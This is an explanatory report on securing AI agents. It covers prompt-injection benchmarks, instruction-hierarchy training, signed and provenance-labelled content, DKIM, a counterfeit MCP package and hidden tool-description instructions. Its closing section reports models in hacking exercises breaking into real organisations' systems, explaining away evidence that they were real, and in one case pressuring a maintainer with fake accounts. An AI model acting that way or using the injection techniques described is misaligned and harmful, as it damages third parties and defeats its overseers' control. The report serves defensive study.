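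Telling instructions from information is difficult even when all the text is correctly labelled. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which a system message forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent reads the same email in two contexts. The email is plain data in the first context, but in the second it amounts to a request to share the details, which the agent should refuse.

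*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measured how much role labels matter inside a model. The researchers put the same passages of web text inside each role's labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then relabelled users' words in real conversations as tool output. If the model had relied on the labels, the classifier should have stopped identifying those words as the user's. In four open models, it still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%.

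Simply stating that the next passage came from the user made the model's internal activity more like its response to user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the model's activity least resembled its response to user text, and 70% when it most resembled it. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

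### Why a model can't check a signature by reading it

Dana could sign her orders, but the model would be the wrong part of the agent to check the signatures. It could manage the toy example with 29 and 33, but with a typical 617-digit RSA key, the check takes 17 multiplications of numbers that long, each followed by a division. By the school method, that is more than six million single-digit multiplications, and one mistake would make the result wrong.

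The checker also needs a digest of the message's exact bytes. A model receives tokens, often after the harness has removed spaces or converted a web page to plain text, so it may not have the exact message that Dana signed. If somebody asks the model whether the signature is valid, it may give the answer that the surrounding text suggests, and a forger can write that text.

A model that can run programs could check a signature correctly, but it might use a public key copied from the forger's email. The harness should therefore choose the key as well as run the check.

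### Training models to rank their sources

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained models to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool output. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, for companies that build products on its models.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then:

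Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids bank transfers and Dana asks the agent to buy a television from Northgate for at most $800. The agent can then choose only among purchases from Northgate that are within the limit and don't use a bank transfer. If a web page contains an instruction to pay another company, none of those purchases would satisfy it, so the agent ignores it.

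But suppose the page tells the agent to add a $40 warranty to a $700 television. Some of the remaining responses include a warranty, so an agent that followed the rule literally would buy it, unless it inferred that Dana didn't want one. An attacker can therefore look for requests that don't conflict with any other instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes a stricter purpose for the tool role, in which the model uses outside content but never obeys it.

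Guo's team at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy like this:

1. They gave it a simple high-ranking instruction that a short program could check, such as never revealing a certain PIN.
2. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. It tried the message out and revised it within a fixed number of attempts.
3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times. The program scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the successful kinds more likely.

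Some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not score well by refusing everything that mentioned a password.

Training raised the share of conflicts the model handled correctly from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The team also paid people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, and to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own responses for violations. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary chats, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The model was also still vulnerable to an attacker that keeps learning. When the team trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacks succeeded more and more often.

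*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had already used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about which instruction ranks higher. Guo and colleagues object that the attacks it used were fixed in advance and that its training was more likely to cause needless refusals. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still give a lower-ranking request so much weight internally that the request overrides the system message.

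The hierarchy also has too few ranks for some situations. If Dana and Sam talk to an agent in the same group chat, their messages both have the user rank, even if only Dana is allowed to spend money. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instruction a numbered rank. The harness sets the number based on the instruction's source, using rules the developer chose, and the model follows the higher-ranking instruction in any conflict.

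Even the best model passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, which had up to 12 ranks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%, although nobody had disguised the conflicts as an attack. The scoring was strict, because a response had to satisfy every winning instruction. The coding tasks had six of these on average, so a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of those tasks (0.86⁶). Still, it isn't safe to let an agent use Dana's card unsupervised if it gets one in seven payment instructions wrong.

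### How often injected instructions work

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on copies of six popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injected texts, which they placed where an outsider could realistically write, such as in a post or the location field of a calendar event. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the injected link or button, which led to another site.

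| Model | Completed the ordinary task without an attack | Diverted by the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama's low attack success rate is less reassuring than GPT-5's, because Llama could rarely do the tasks. Small changes to the attacks had large effects. Attacks using buttons worked more than three times as often as those using links, and mentioning the user's task raised success by up to nearly six times. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average.

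A click alone does not cause a loss, and these models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated test, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions.

Those rates are per attack, and attackers can try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, has a benchmark of about 1,800 injections that worked on several models in its public competitions. On average across its scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 in the Fable 5.1 system card, where most models from other companies were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI and Anthropic used slightly different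 sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested its model with safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off those designed specifically against prompt injection.

A stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios, did much better. Given 200 attempts at each scenario against Claude Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 38 of them, or 36 with an extra filter that looks for injected instructions. Without the filter, all the successes came from requests that a safety system had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But users get the combined system, so an attacker can still exploit the older model. Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios.

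Even at OpenAI's 99.79%, if somebody sent a million agents injections as effective as those in the test, about 2,100 agents would follow them. Training has clearly made agents much harder to hijack, but a bank wouldn't accept a password check that let in one wrong password in 500.

### Tagging the principal's words

Another approach is to mark Dana's words in a way that outsiders can't copy. In the simplest version, the harness draws a long random string, puts it before and after each of Dana's messages, and tells the model to take orders only from text between two copies of the string. It also removes the string from everything else the model reads. An attacker can't guess the string, but the agent might reveal it in an email, so the harness should change it often.

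The main weakness is that the model still has to respect the tag. A web page may still influence the model by presenting text as the user's words, as the experiments on role confusion suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that changing how the ranks were written lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. Reminders don't reliably help. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. For the version they had trained to follow the hierarchy, such additions gave little extra protection and caused a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both protection and ability.

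Several proposals therefore have ordinary software check the tags. In *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, software computes a digest from a prompt's origin, content and other details and adds it to the tag. The software checks the digest before the model reads the prompt, and can reject the prompt if the check fails. This stops a forger only if the calculation includes a secret, since anyone can compute an ordinary digest. It also doesn't stop untagged text on a web page from influencing the model.

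*Encrypted Prompt* (2025) protects the agent's actions as well, by adding an encrypted block to the prompt that lists the user's current permissions. According to the summary in *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025), the server checks these permissions before carrying out any action the model proposes. If they don't cover the action, the server can refuse or ask the user. A forged instruction may still mislead the model, but it doesn't give the model any new permissions.

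*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends this to agents that write instructions for other agents. Each prompt carries a signature, a policy and a reference to the prompt it came from. As with a macaroon, a new prompt can add restrictions but never remove them. If Dana's order allows $800, no web page can lead her agent to write a valid instruction for $900. A malicious page could still lead the agent to order the wrong television within that limit.

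### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what the model reading an email can affect, in case the email fools it. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models. One plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL adds labels that record where each piece of data came from.

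Suppose Dana tells her agent to pay the invoice Northgate emailed her, up to $800. Her inbox also contains an email from a forger posing as her, who tells the agent that Northgate has changed banks and gives a new account number. An ordinary agent might read both emails and send the money to the forger.

With CaMeL, the planning model sees only Dana's order and writes a short program, which might look like this:

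```
invoice = find_email("Northgate television invoice")
amount = quarantined_model(invoice, "What is the total?")
payee = saved_payee("Northgate")
pay(payee, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels the invoice as coming from the inbox, and `amount` inherits that label because the second model took it from the invoice. It labels `payee` as coming from Dana's saved payees. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, explains that the labels also record who may read each value, so the harness can, for example, stop the agent from emailing Dana's bank details to a shop.

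Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. For this payment, the policy could require the payee to come from Dana's order or her saved payees, and the amount to be at most $800.

| Value | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate's saved account, as payee | Dana's saved payees | Allow |
| $560, as the amount | Inbox | Allow, because it is within the limit |
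| The account in the forged email, as payee | Inbox | Deny |

The program above never looks for a payee in the inbox, so the forged email can't change where the money goes. The last row matters if the planning model writes a worse program that gets the account number from the second model. The forger could then supply the number, but the policy would block the payment. The policy checks the label, not the email's text, so a more convincing email would still fail.

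The forger could still send a false invoice for $800, and the agent might overpay Northgate. The policy would also block the payment if Dana really had emailed a new account number, so she would have to confirm the number in a way the harness can check.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, while completing about as many tasks. CaMeL is probably less suitable when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. If Dana asks her agent to "do whatever the plumber's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps in advance, and Dana has in effect told the agent to take orders from the email.

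The interpreter can also be a weak point. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as the way errors can redirect a program make it hard to guarantee where information goes. It suggests a simpler language with limits on loops. The original CaMeL also checks each call against its policies as the call happens. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a whole plan before it runs.

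Another gap arises when agents work together, because an injection in a database can affect the agent that reads it, and that agent may pass it to another in an apparently ordinary reply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses this problem with a defence that reduces the number of tasks agents complete, and predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The safe assumption for Dana's agent is that anything another agent sends is untrusted unless it comes with labels that the harness can verify.

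### Checking the sender before the model reads the message

CaMeL assumes that the order really came from Dana. If an impostor can get a message into the user role, the planning model will write a program for the impostor, and every label will be correct. This was the problem when Ash accepted a false owner on Discord. The harness can prevent this with a simple check:

1. When Dana sets up the agent, she logs in to Discord, and the harness saves her account's permanent ID.
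2. When a message arrives, the harness reads the sender's ID from the data that Discord's servers supply with it. The sender can't edit this ID.
3. If the ID matches, the harness gives the model the message in the user role. Otherwise it uses the tool role and adds a note that the sender is not the owner.
4. Before the agent pays money or deletes files, the harness checks that the task began with a message from the saved ID.

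Moving to a new private channel would not have helped the impostor, because the harness keeps the ID outside the conversation. Shapira and colleagues' suggestion of putting the ID in Ash's permanent instructions is better than nothing, but it leaves the model to compare two long numbers while someone may be trying to talk it out of doing so. The harness's check also catches strangers who claim to speak for the agent's developer, since it assigns roles by account, regardless of what anyone claims.

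Zhang and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the harness ranks each instruction by its source. Their low scores show why step 4 matters. A model may receive the right verdict and still fail to act on it, so the harness itself has to enforce the verdict for payments and deletions.

Email needs a different check, because senders can put any address in the "From" line. Many mail servers sign messages using a standard called DKIM, and the harness can check the signature against a key published by the sender's domain. If the signature is valid and its domain matches the one in Dana's address, then her mail provider's server signed the message. The harness still relies on the provider to stop its other customers from using her address. Dana could instead sign important orders with a key on her phone.

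A thief who takes over Dana's Discord account will pass the check because the ID will match. For large payments, the harness can ask for approval through something the thief is less likely to have, such as a passkey on her phone. Asking through the same Discord account, as the agents Doug and Mira did, would not stop the thief, who controls that account.

Dana may also paste a stranger's words into her own message. If she copies in an email and asks for a summary, the harness correctly identifies her as the sender, but the model receives the whole email in the user role. Similarly, a valid signature on an invoice doesn't turn its text into an order from Dana. Zhang and colleagues' ranks can apply to part of a message, so a harness could give pasted text a lower rank if Dana put it in a separate box. If she doesn't, the harness can still show her any new payee and ask her to confirm it before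 the agent pays.

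## What can signed content and provenance records prove?

An agent that treats an email or a PDF as information won't obey it, but it still has to decide whether to believe it. Dana's agent has the laboratory's PDF about the television, and if it also considers a second-hand set, it will have photographs that a stranger took. A provenance record is an account of where such content came from and how it has changed since.

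The main system for photographs, video and audio is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records, called Content Credentials, also work in PDFs.

### How a camera makes a Content Credential

Suppose the seller's camera supports C2PA. Under version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, the camera creates the record like this:

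1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, about such things as the camera model and where it took the picture.
2. It computes a digest of the image file and puts it in another assertion, which ties the record to this file. The calculation skips the part of the file where the record itself will go.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a digest of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and stores everything in the file, including its certificate.

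Anyone who alters an assertion changes its digest, which then no longer matches the claim. Altering the claim makes the signature fail.

If the seller crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor checks the camera's record, keeps it and adds a new one with its own signature. The new record describes the crop and contains a digest of the cropped file. An agent can follow these records back to the camera, but only the newest digest can match the agent's file. The agent has to trust that the editor checked the earlier steps honestly.

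A file's history can also have gaps, because a program that doesn't support C2PA adds nothing to it. C2PA (2025) accepts such gaps and suggests that people can still trust the file based on its latest signer.

### Checking one photograph

When Dana's agent downloads the seller's photograph, its harness can check the record in five steps:

1. It looks for a record in the file, and then at any web address that the file or the server gives for one.
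2. It checks the signature and tries to trace the certificate to an authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains one list, and users can add other authorities or individual signers.
3. It checks that the certificate was in date when the camera signed. A signed timestamp from an independent authority can show this. Without one, the harness has to use today's date, so the record stops verifying when the certificate expires.
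4. It finds out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
5. It recalculates the digests and checks any earlier records.

| Result | What may have happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Nobody signed the file, or something removed the record | Almost nothing about its origin |
| The file doesn't match its digest | Someone altered the picture, or a server compressed it | The signer didn't vouch for this version |
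| Expired certificate and no valid timestamp | The record may just be old | The harness can't confirm the signature was made in time |
| Revoked certificate | Someone may have misused the key or the camera | The signature is no longer good evidence |
| Valid, but from an unknown signer | An honest signer isn't on the list, or a forger made a key | Whoever has this key signed this file |
| Valid, from a trusted signer | An authority on the list certified the signer | This signer vouched for these bytes |

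A common C2PA software library reduces all this to three results, which docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState* lists as Invalid, Valid and Trusted. "Valid" means that the signature and digests are correct but the signer isn't on a trust list. A model that receives only that word could easily misread it, so the harness should also pass on the signer's name and the reason for the result.

The harness should accept the laboratory's PDF only if its record is signed with the laboratory's key. Otherwise, a supplier could change the energy rating and replace the laboratory's record with one signed by a different key, and the file would still have a valid record.

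Even "Trusted" may not be enough, because C2PA's list is for makers of hardware and software. That status can show that a recognised editing program signed the PDF, but not who was using the program. For news, Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes a separate list of certificates belonging to real news organisations. It also reports that only products that have passed C2PA's certification programme can now produce signatures that count as trusted.

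*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the programme is weaker than it sounds, because certification relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and nobody examines the source code.

### The pug in the cockpit

A valid record doesn't show that the scene is real. The seller could photograph somebody else's television, or a picture of one on a screen, and the camera would sign the result. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a cryptographically valid record can label an image as human-made even if an AI model generated every pixel. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that an attacker can also re-sign someone else's file with new claims.

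In 2025 a photographer got a camera to sign an AI-generated image directly, without pointing it at a screen. Nikon had added C2PA to its Z6III camera on 27 August. Within about a week, Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains how he exploited it:

1. He generated an image of a pug flying a plane.
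2. He converted it to Nikon's own file format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III that had no C2PA certificate.
3. He gave that file to the certified camera as part of a multiple exposure.
4. The camera signed the result, which was an exact digital copy of the AI image.

The camera was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own authority to sign something another person had supplied. Horshack hadn't stolen the camera's key or broken the signature scheme.

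Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. This was the right response, but it also removed the proof from honest customers' photographs. The forgery still passed, because the available checking tools didn't test for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that test on, his images failed.

Golaszewski and colleagues later tested two certified tools on the signed AI image. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The specification allows this because it treats a record as valid unless a revocation check returns "revoked", so a tool that skips the online check can still pass the file. Dana's harness should run the check and treat a skipped check as a failure.

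Golaszewski and colleagues also changed details in signed files without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location out of the digest so that people can remove it for privacy. The team entered a false location, and a certified tool displayed it without a warning. A harness can guard against this by checking for the status code that the specification defines for files with such unprotected parts.

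They also replaced timestamps. The signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so an attacker can remove the original timestamp and get a new one for the same signature. An honest timestamp authority would give the current date, which could make last year's photograph of a working television look as if it was taken this morning. The team concluded that people shouldn't yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

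### Why a missing record proves little

Cameras and phones that sign pictures are becoming more common, but few of the resulting records reach readers. Leica sold the first consumer model in 2023, Google's Pixel 10 phones support C2PA, and Canon (2026) began offering a system for news organisations in May.

*Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by the news industry standards body IPTC, found C2PA records on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 news publishers on 1 November 2026. In July it had found them on only 15 of 6,845 images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 13 of those 15 were valid, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other signer, and four were on IPTC's website.

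The share was higher among images that people submitted to an AI-image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that 5.8% of 31,734 submissions had C2PA provenance data. People chose to check these images, so they probably aren't typical of images on the web.

Provenance records often disappear before content reaches the reader. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Many agent harnesses show the model a screenshot of a page, which has none of the original files' records, so the harness has to download an image file to check its record.

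Some people also have good reasons to remove a record. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker gives her name when she sets up C2PA-enabled software. When she later wants to send footage to reporters anonymously, the record might identify her.

A missing provenance record is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine content has records. Suppose that fakes never have records, and that an agent estimates a 20% chance that a news photograph is fake. If 0.54% of genuine photographs have records, finding none raises that chance only to 20.1%.

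By contrast, France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC. If 99% of genuine copies from its website had valid records, a missing record would raise the same 20% chance of a fake to 96%. An agent should therefore treat a missing record as suspicious only when it knows that the supposed source normally signs its work and that the file came by a route that preserves the record.

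### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive some changes that would remove a C2PA record. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to what its AI models generate. In an image, SynthID alters the pixels too slightly for people to notice, but Google's detector can find the changes.

A text watermark works by influencing a model's choice of words. In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of all possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often. Ordinary text would contain about 50 favoured words in every 100. The odds of a 100-word passage containing at least 70 by chance are about 1 in 25,000, but the odds of a 20-word message containing at least 14, the same proportion, are about 1 in 17. Short messages are therefore hard to judge. Rewriting a text also weakens its watermark. According to Masnick, Anthropic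 added text watermarks in 2026 because of EU rules.

Watermarks and C2PA records answer different questions:

| | C2PA record | AI watermark such as SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Who signed the file and what they stated about it | That a particular company's AI probably produced some of the content |
| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still detectable |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the file and a trust list | Usually only someone with access to the company's detector |
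| If there is none | The origin is unknown | Another company's AI, or a person, may have made it |

If the picture of the television had an AI watermark, Dana's agent could conclude that it is probably synthetic. A missing watermark wouldn't show that the picture is genuine, or even rule out AI, since a forger can use a model that doesn't add watermarks.

Watermarks and C2PA records work better together. A watermark can contain a reference to a C2PA record stored elsewhere, so a harness can recover the record after a website has removed it from the file. If an image has a signed record listing a person as the photographer but a watermark identifying it as AI-generated, the agent has a specific reason to investigate, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests.

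Judging images by their appearance is a poor substitute for checking provenance records. Uravation's checker also analysed how images looked. Of the images labelled as AI-generated in their C2PA records, it rated only 39.9% as likely to be AI-generated.

Agents may soon be able to check watermarks more easily. Fact checkers have had to upload images by hand to each AI company's detector. In *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, CEPIC expects the code to give outside software free access to these detectors, even for files that have lost their metadata.

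### What an email signature says about the sender

Most of the evidence an agent handles isn't photographs. An agent that reads Dana's mail has to judge many emails a day, and most legitimate companies already sign theirs with DKIM. A signed email from Northgate might have these lines at the top, with the long values shortened:

```
From: orders@northgate.example
To: dana@mail.example
DKIM-Signature: d=northgate.example; s=key2026;
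    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=2jUS...; b=Vx9q...
```

`d` is the domain that takes responsibility for the email, and `s` identifies which of that domain's public keys the receiver should fetch from the DNS. `h` lists the header lines that the signature covers, `bh` is a digest of the email's body, and `b` is the signature. If the check succeeds, a server with northgate.example's private key signed these lines and this body.

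DKIM doesn't require `d` to match the domain in the "From" line. Another standard, DMARC, checks that the "From" domain matches the one in a valid DKIM signature or, failing that, the domain of a server allowed to send the mail. Northgate can publish a request for receivers to reject email that fails this check.

A pass identifies only a domain, which may be a lookalike. Someone who has broken into a Northgate employee's mailbox can also send email with Northgate's signature. The email from Varonis's impostor "Dan" would normally have carried a valid signature from gmail.com, so the harness also has to check that the supposed sender uses that domain.

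Attackers can also get a company to sign their words. In April 2025 Nick Johnson, a software developer, received an email from no-reply@google.com about a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. The email passed the DKIM check because Google had signed it. The attackers had opened a Google account and registered an app whose name was the text of the scam. When they gave the app access to their own account, Google automatically emailed them a security alert that included the app's name. They forwarded the alert to their victims.

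The signature remained valid because DKIM covers the email but not the address the mail system delivers it to. The signed "To" line still had the attackers' own address, so a harness could have noticed that Google hadn't addressed the alert to Johnson. This check isn't a firm rule, since newsletters and blind copies often have a different address there too.

A failed DKIM check doesn't prove fraud, because a mailing list can break the signature by adding a footer to the body. The harness should ignore any "dkim=pass" that the sender has typed into the email.

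### A counterfeit tool that copied every email

Fake software can do an agent more harm than a fake photograph because the agent runs the software. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a harness use outside programs, called tool servers. A tool server sends the model a description of what each tool does. MCP deliberately does not cover identity, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so the harness needs another way to find out who made a server.

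Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, published an MCP server's code on GitHub. Somebody copied it and released it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, where Postmark had published nothing under that name. The first 15 versions worked normally. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the impostor. Koi Security, which discovered this, estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week.

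Package signing would not have exposed the impostor. npm signs the packages it distributes, so a harness can confirm that nobody altered a package after npm received it. Every version of postmark-mcp would have passed that check. An author's signature would also have been valid, because the same person published the good versions and the bad one.

Build provenance gives a harness something more useful to compare. It is a signed statement of which source code a package came from:

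1. A build service, such as the one GitHub runs, fetches the source code and makes the package.
2. The service states the package's digest, the code repository it used and the exact version of the code.
3. A signing service called Sigstore confirms which repository's build is running and issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The build service signs the statement, and a public log records the signature.
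4. The harness checks the signature and the digest, then compares the repository with the one it expects.

The impostor could have produced a valid statement naming their own repository. Only the comparison in step 4 would have revealed the problem, and it requires the harness to get the correct repository from another source, such as a link on Postmark's website. A missing statement proves little, because many legitimate packages don't have one.

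Build provenance also doesn't show that the source code is safe. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems. A maintainer known as Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the project's trust, then added the backdoor and signed the releases. The signatures were valid and the signer was authorised. Provenance might have helped a little, because the released files included a malicious script that wasn't in the public repository. But the main malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data.

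Tool descriptions also need protection, since the model reads them. Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that instructions hidden in a description could get an agent to hand over private files, and that a server could change its description after the user had approved it. A harness can save a digest of each description at approval and ask the user to approve it again if it changes. It can do the same for the server's package, which would have kept an agent on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp until someone reviewed the update. A tool server that runs on someone else's computer is harder to control, because its operator can change the code without changing the description.

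Agents add another risk by inventing package names. In a 2025 study, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. Those models are old now, but an attacker can still register an invented name, sign the package properly and wait for agents to install it.

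### Do agents use provenance?

There appears to be no published test of whether agents consult Content Credentials when judging an image, or whether doing so improves their decisions. The existing experiments involve people. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports on one with more than 6,000 participants, but greater trust is an improvement only if the content is trustworthy.

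Agents probably won't look for provenance unprompted, since the two ScamWorld agents allowed to consult outside sources never did. They may also trust a "verified" label too much, as Mao and colleagues' orchestrator apparently did. An agent told only that a photograph is "verified" might likewise pay for a television that the seller doesn't own.

The wording of the result could therefore matter as much as the check. "A Nikon camera signed this file, which doesn't show that the scene is real" is harder to misread than a green tick, though nobody seems to have tested that on agents either. For software, the harness can refuse to install a package unless its provenance names an approved repository, which avoids relying on the model's judgement.

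## Can an agent tell whether its surroundings are real and whether its developer is speaking?

Every check described so far relies on the harness to verify Northgate's signature, compare Dana's account ID and pass the correct result to the model. Someone who controlled the harness could show the model an imaginary shop and an imaginary Dana, and report that all the signatures were valid. Developers do this when they test models in simulations. In 2026 several models mistook the real internet for part of an exercise and broke into strangers' systems.

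### Exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents in which a model got into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

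In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four incidents, the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it said about its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
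| An internal research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet, among other contestants' targets | Broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed users' records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Entered an outsider's system after a faulty command had kept it from giving up |

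### How the models weighed the evidence

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed the results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only three results (1%) as coming from real systems. It wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it acknowledged that going ahead on the real site would be wrong, then decided that the site was probably simulated.

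The internal research model did investigate whether its surroundings were real. It received genuine security certificates, but it found that a well-known public file store was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of this evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model during the run. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the investigation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

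Anthropic also paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. When it admitted some chance of harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thinks it shouldn't have inferred what the models believed from what they said. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

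### Telling the model the truth

If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about whether the website was real, better evidence should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing what the model had seen and letting it continue. When Anthropic added signs of a real website just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the site might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

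Telling the model plainly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from carrying out its original plan, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence because it already knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice from the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

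The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), hadn't told them not to use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

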